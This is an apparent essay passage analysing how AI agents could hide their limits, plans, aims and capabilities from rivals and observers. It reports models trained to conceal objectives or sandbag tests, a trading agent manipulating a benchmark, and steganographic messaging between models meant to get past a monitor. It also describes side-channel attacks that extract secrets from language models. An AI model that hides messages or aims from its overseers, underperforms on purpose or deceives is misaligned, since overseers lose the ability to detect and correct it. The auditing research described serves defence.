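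A real negotiation would be slower, since refusals count as evidence too. A refusal is 40% likely if the agent has the lower limit and 70% likely if it has the higher one, so each refusal multiplies the odds by 4/7. An agent with a limit of 40 reveals about 0.28 bits of evidence per round on average, where one bit doubles the odds. The rival would typically need about 25 rounds to reach odds of 128 to 1.

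But the number of rounds grows slowly with the rival's initial uncertainty. If he had started with odds of a thousand to one against the limit being 40, ten more concessions would have brought him to about the same point. By contrast, when a codebreaker has to search for a key, ten more bits make the search about a thousand times longer.

The rival can also use fainter evidence. Suppose a slightly quicker reply, or a slightly milder choice of words, is only 5% more likely if the limit is 40. One such hint is almost worthless, but a hundred independent ones would turn even odds into odds of about 131 to 1. A more capable rival will notice more of these hints. A more capable agent can suppress them, but only if it knows which of its habits depend on its limit.

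The agent could also copy the behaviour of one with a limit of 60, conceding in only 30% of rounds. The odds would then stay even however long the rival watched. But to disguise itself completely, the agent would have to reject every final offer below 60. If the rival's final offer were 50, the agent would turn it down for a fight in which it expects 40, and so lose 10 on average. An agent gives up almost nothing by encrypting a message, but hiding its limit leaves it worse off whenever the limit would have led it to act differently.

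### Getting round the cipher

Encryption can protect a stored plan while the agent isn't using it, which may be for months, but the agent has to decrypt the plan to follow it. The plan and the key are then both in the computer's memory, where anyone who controls the computer can copy them. Homomorphic encryption would let the agent compute on the plan without decrypting it, but the agent would still have to decrypt whatever it decided to do.

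The agent could limit the damage by dividing a plan into ten steps, encrypting each with its own key, and decrypting one at a time. A thief who broke in once would learn only one step, if the other nine keys were stored where he couldn't reach them.

When intelligence agencies cannot break a cipher, they already attack computers and steal keys instead, and a 256-bit key is no harder to copy than a 128-bit one. In June 2013 someone asked Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents about the NSA, whether encrypting email protected it from the agency. In his answer, reprinted in CERIAS's *Just sayin*, he said that strong encryption works if people implement it properly, but that the security of the devices at either end is "so terrifically weak" that the NSA can often find a way round it. The documents he leaked also showed that American and British agencies had stolen a huge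 number of private encryption keys, according to The Intercept (2015).

A key can leak even if it never leaves its device. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed how to recover a secret exponent from the time a device takes to use it. The device raises each number it receives to the same secret power by repeated squaring, with an extra multiplication for each 1 in the exponent's binary form. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied.

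1. The observer records many of the numbers that the device receives, together with the time it takes to answer each one.
2. He guesses the first bit of the exponent and calculates how long the device would take over that step for each number.
3. He subtracts these times from the totals. If the guess is right, he has removed a real source of variation, so the remaining times vary less. If it is wrong, they tend to vary more.
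4. He keeps the better guess and goes on to the next bit, using the same measurements.

A wrong guess soon becomes obvious, because the later predictions no longer match the measurements, and the observer can go back and correct it.

This is the piece-by-piece solution that Shannon warned about, applied to a calculation with no known mathematical shortcut. Kocher showed that the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the length of the exponent. Doubling the length from 256 bits to 512 squares the number of possible exponents but only about doubles the measurements. He tested the method on a standard software toolkit running on a 120-megahertz PC, where a multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds and typically varied by 12 microseconds. With 250 measurements, he could tell the right value of a pair of exponent bits from a wrong one about 88% of the time.

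Random delays are a poor defence, because the number of measurements an observer needs grows only with the square of the added noise. If an observer needs 1,000 measurements when the times typically vary by 10 milliseconds, random delays that vary by a full second raise this to about 10 million, but each answer then takes several seconds. Kocher recommended a better method called blinding. The device multiplies each incoming number by a secret random one before the calculation and corrects for it afterwards, so the observer cannot predict how long any step should take. Blinding adds little computation, so a hider who knows about this kind of leak can often close it easily, but he has to think of it before an observer does.

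AI systems have made such mistakes easier to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that later attacked HAWK as strikingly good at computer security. Anthropic says the model found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. The flaws were programmers' errors, and the mathematics behind the ciphers was sound. When Anthropic announced the model, it also started a project that uses it to help secure critical software, so hiders can search for the same errors. As both sides improve, an agent's stored plans become safer if hiders find and fix the errors first, but less safe if they are slow, whatever the length of the key.

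### Size and timing

Language models leak information in a similar way to Kocher's device, because some reasoning takes longer to generate than other reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers keep it private. Customers who build software on the models receive an encrypted copy, which their programs send back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined these copies over a weekend and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026).

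Green could not read or alter the encrypted reasoning, but he could see its length. He gave a model a secret and told it never to reveal the secret. Then he asked it to do an easy calculation if a certain bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. The model followed its instructions, but the encrypted reasoning was much longer when the bit was 1. The token count and response time showed the same difference. By repeating the test for each bit, ten times in the experiment he plots, he could extract secrets that an application's developer had told the model to keep.

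He calls the result a hobby project. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce what he reported. But he points out that no change to the encryption would fix the leak, because it comes from how much the model thinks. A model could decide whether a request is allowed before reasoning about the secret, but that decision often takes reasoning too.

The encryption was also badly applied. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that its researchers later recovered hidden reasoning in readable form. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) notes that competitors could use such reasoning to train rival systems. A developer can encrypt a model's weights on disk and guard them during use, but a rival with enough of the model's output to learn from may not need them. Selling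 the model's answers therefore partly conflicts with keeping its abilities exclusive.

Ordinary conversations with a model leak information too. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) examined the encrypted traffic of 28 popular language models, which send their answers a piece at a time. It reports near-perfect classification of what users were asking about from the size and timing of the packets. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several such studies. In one, the attacker extracted the contents of a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens a second. To defend against this, that study proposes padding the packets and sending several tokens at a time.

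Padding can remove this leak completely. If an agent's messages vary evenly between 100 and 1,000 bytes, it can pad each one to 1,000 bytes. The average message then takes about 1.8 times as much bandwidth, and the observer learns nothing from its size. If the agent also sends one message every second, whether or not it has anything to say, he learns nothing from the timing either, though he still knows that the two agents have a channel. The bandwidth this requires doesn't rise as the observer becomes more capable, so the argument from encryption fits messages better than the agent's other secrets.

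To hide that as well, the agents need steganography. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 could not do it. Mixtral 8x7B sent messages undetected 16% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 26%. In this test, equal progress on both sides favoured the hider. But even GPT-4 failed about three times out of four, and all these models are now old.

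### Observers who can inspect the model

An observer who owns a model can not only watch its traffic but also read every weight, run the model as often as he likes and retrain it. If aims and capabilities were easy to read from the inside, he should be able to find them. Researchers have tested this with audit games, in which one team trains a model to hide something and another team looks for it.

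*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes an early game in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The model's makers had trained it to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers that rate a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

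A game with human auditors is hard to repeat because they can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

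| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus the best tool for generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools, though they sometimes helped a great deal. One model was biased against regulating AI, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in 8 with a tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable features. Two of the prompting tools raised the number to 15.

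The honesty tool did harm by making models confess to faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. In other cases the investigator misread evidence that was in plain view. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

A model's training affected the investigator's success at least as much as the tools did. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were the easiest to audit, and the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs when their training against confession was relatively weak. The average success rate was only 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been explicitly penalised for confessing.

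None of these models used cryptography, so better tools could in principle uncover what they hide. A more capable investigator with more time might already do better. *AuditBench* trained its models narrowly, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that aims instilled this way may leave clearer traces than aims that develop gradually. The success rates may therefore overstate how well the same tools would work on a model whose makers didn't know what it was hiding.

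Hidden capabilities have also proved difficult to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute with five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Once they could also train the models, they caught the underperformer they had missed, but still got only two of the five right.

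But training exposed the capability much more reliably than it exposed the deception. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors couldn't tell from an improvement whether a model had been holding back. An observer who wants to know what a model can do may not care whether it had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks in question to remove any hidden underperformance. They add that the two models, which had been trained to do badly unless given a password, may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

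A developer can train its own model before a test, but one agent can't normally retrain a rival before a negotiation. It has to rely on what the rival does in public, and a rival that saves a capability for a single surprise may show no sign of it until then. Using a capability reveals it, so one that earns money every day is harder to hide than one that matters only in a war.

### Whether capable agents will become readable to one another

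Some people expect very capable agents to understand each other well enough to avoid war. Fighting wastes resources, so if two agents would fight only because one has misjudged the other, both could gain from correcting the mistake. Such agents should be better than people at drawing conclusions from evidence, and because they are programs, they could show each other their code, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's players do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that models derived from the same base model may also find it easier to reason about one another.

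The opposing view focuses on agents' incentives rather than their ability. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that even artificial general intelligences might not avoid costly conflicts, meaning those in which all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. One reason, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, is that bargaining failures come from the agents' incentives and not from any lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them by default. The same report predicts that as communication gets easier, agents' reasons for keeping information private will become the more important limit on what they share.

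In the dispute over the resource worth 100, this can happen without any mistake. Suppose the rival can make one final offer, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is strong, with a limit of 60, and a 70% chance that its limit is 40. If he offers 60, the agent always accepts and he keeps 40. If he offers 40, an agent with the lower limit accepts and he keeps 60, but a strong agent fights. He wins that fight 30% of the time and loses 10 by fighting, so he expects 20.

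Offering 40 earns him an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48, which is better than 40, so he offers 40 and accepts a 30% risk of a war that would waste 20 in total. A more intelligent rival with the same information would do the same, because the calculation is already correct.

More information would change his decision or make it safer. At odds of 128 to 1, the same offer leads to war less than once in a hundred times. If he knew that the agent was strong, he would offer 60 and there would be no war. The optimists are therefore right that reading each other better would prevent wars of this kind. But how well he can read the agent depends on how much evidence it gives away, which the agent partly controls.

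A strong agent wants the other side to know its strength. If the two sides divided the resource according to the true odds, it would get 70 without a fight, compared with an expected 60 from a fight. But it may not be believed. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, the owner of a sound used car would like buyers to know its condition, but they cannot simply take the seller's word for it. A strong agent that can prove its strength avoids this problem, so private information about strength should become rarer as proofs become easier, at least for the kinds of strength that a computer can check.

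A weaker agent gains from being mistaken for a strong one, and training may teach it to deceive without anyone intending this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a trading agent trained only to maximise profit. It learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market.

The same report also describes researchers improving both sides of such a contest over spoofing, in which a trader places orders it doesn't mean to carry out, to give a false impression of demand. As the researchers refined their detection methods, the spoofing strategy could adapt and escape detection, but it became less effective at misleading the market. A spammer has the same problem when he gets past a filter by misspelling his advertisement until it no longer persuades many people. The agent that disguised its limit by rejecting an offer of 50 also got worse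 results because of the disguise.

This suggests that better observers will make it harder for agents to hide their aims, but won't necessarily make those aims visible. An agent will stop hiding an aim when the drawbacks of hiding it outweigh the benefits. Aims that affect many everyday decisions should therefore become easier to detect, because an agent would have to distort all of those decisions to hide them. An aim that matters only in rare circumstances can be hidden with almost no distortion, and observers have little chance to see it.

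An observer with a copy of the agent could overcome this by simulating the rare circumstances as often as he liked. But the agent may be unwilling to hand one over, because a rival with a complete copy could keep the weights and learn the agent's limit and other secrets. The copy might also detect the simulation and behave differently, a problem auditors already have with models that underperform in tests. And the rival would still have to check that the copy was genuine.

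Evidence about an agent also goes out of date. Suppose a rival needs 25 weekly rounds of negotiation, or about six months, to work out how strong an agent is. If the agent's developer replaces its weights every three months, the rival never finishes, unless he can tell how much of what he learned about the old version applies to the new one. People who deal with a company or a government can usually assume that it will be much the same next year. Rapid progress in AI makes this assumption less safe for agents, so they may be hardest to assess while they are improving fastest.

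Agents that could read each other perfectly might still fight. Suppose agents A and B have even odds today, but both know that A will have an 80% chance of winning next year. They could agree on an equal split now, but A could reopen the dispute later, when B would expect only 10 from a fight and could hope for about 20 from a settlement. B expects 40 if it fights today, so it does better to attack at once unless A can bind itself to keep the agreement.
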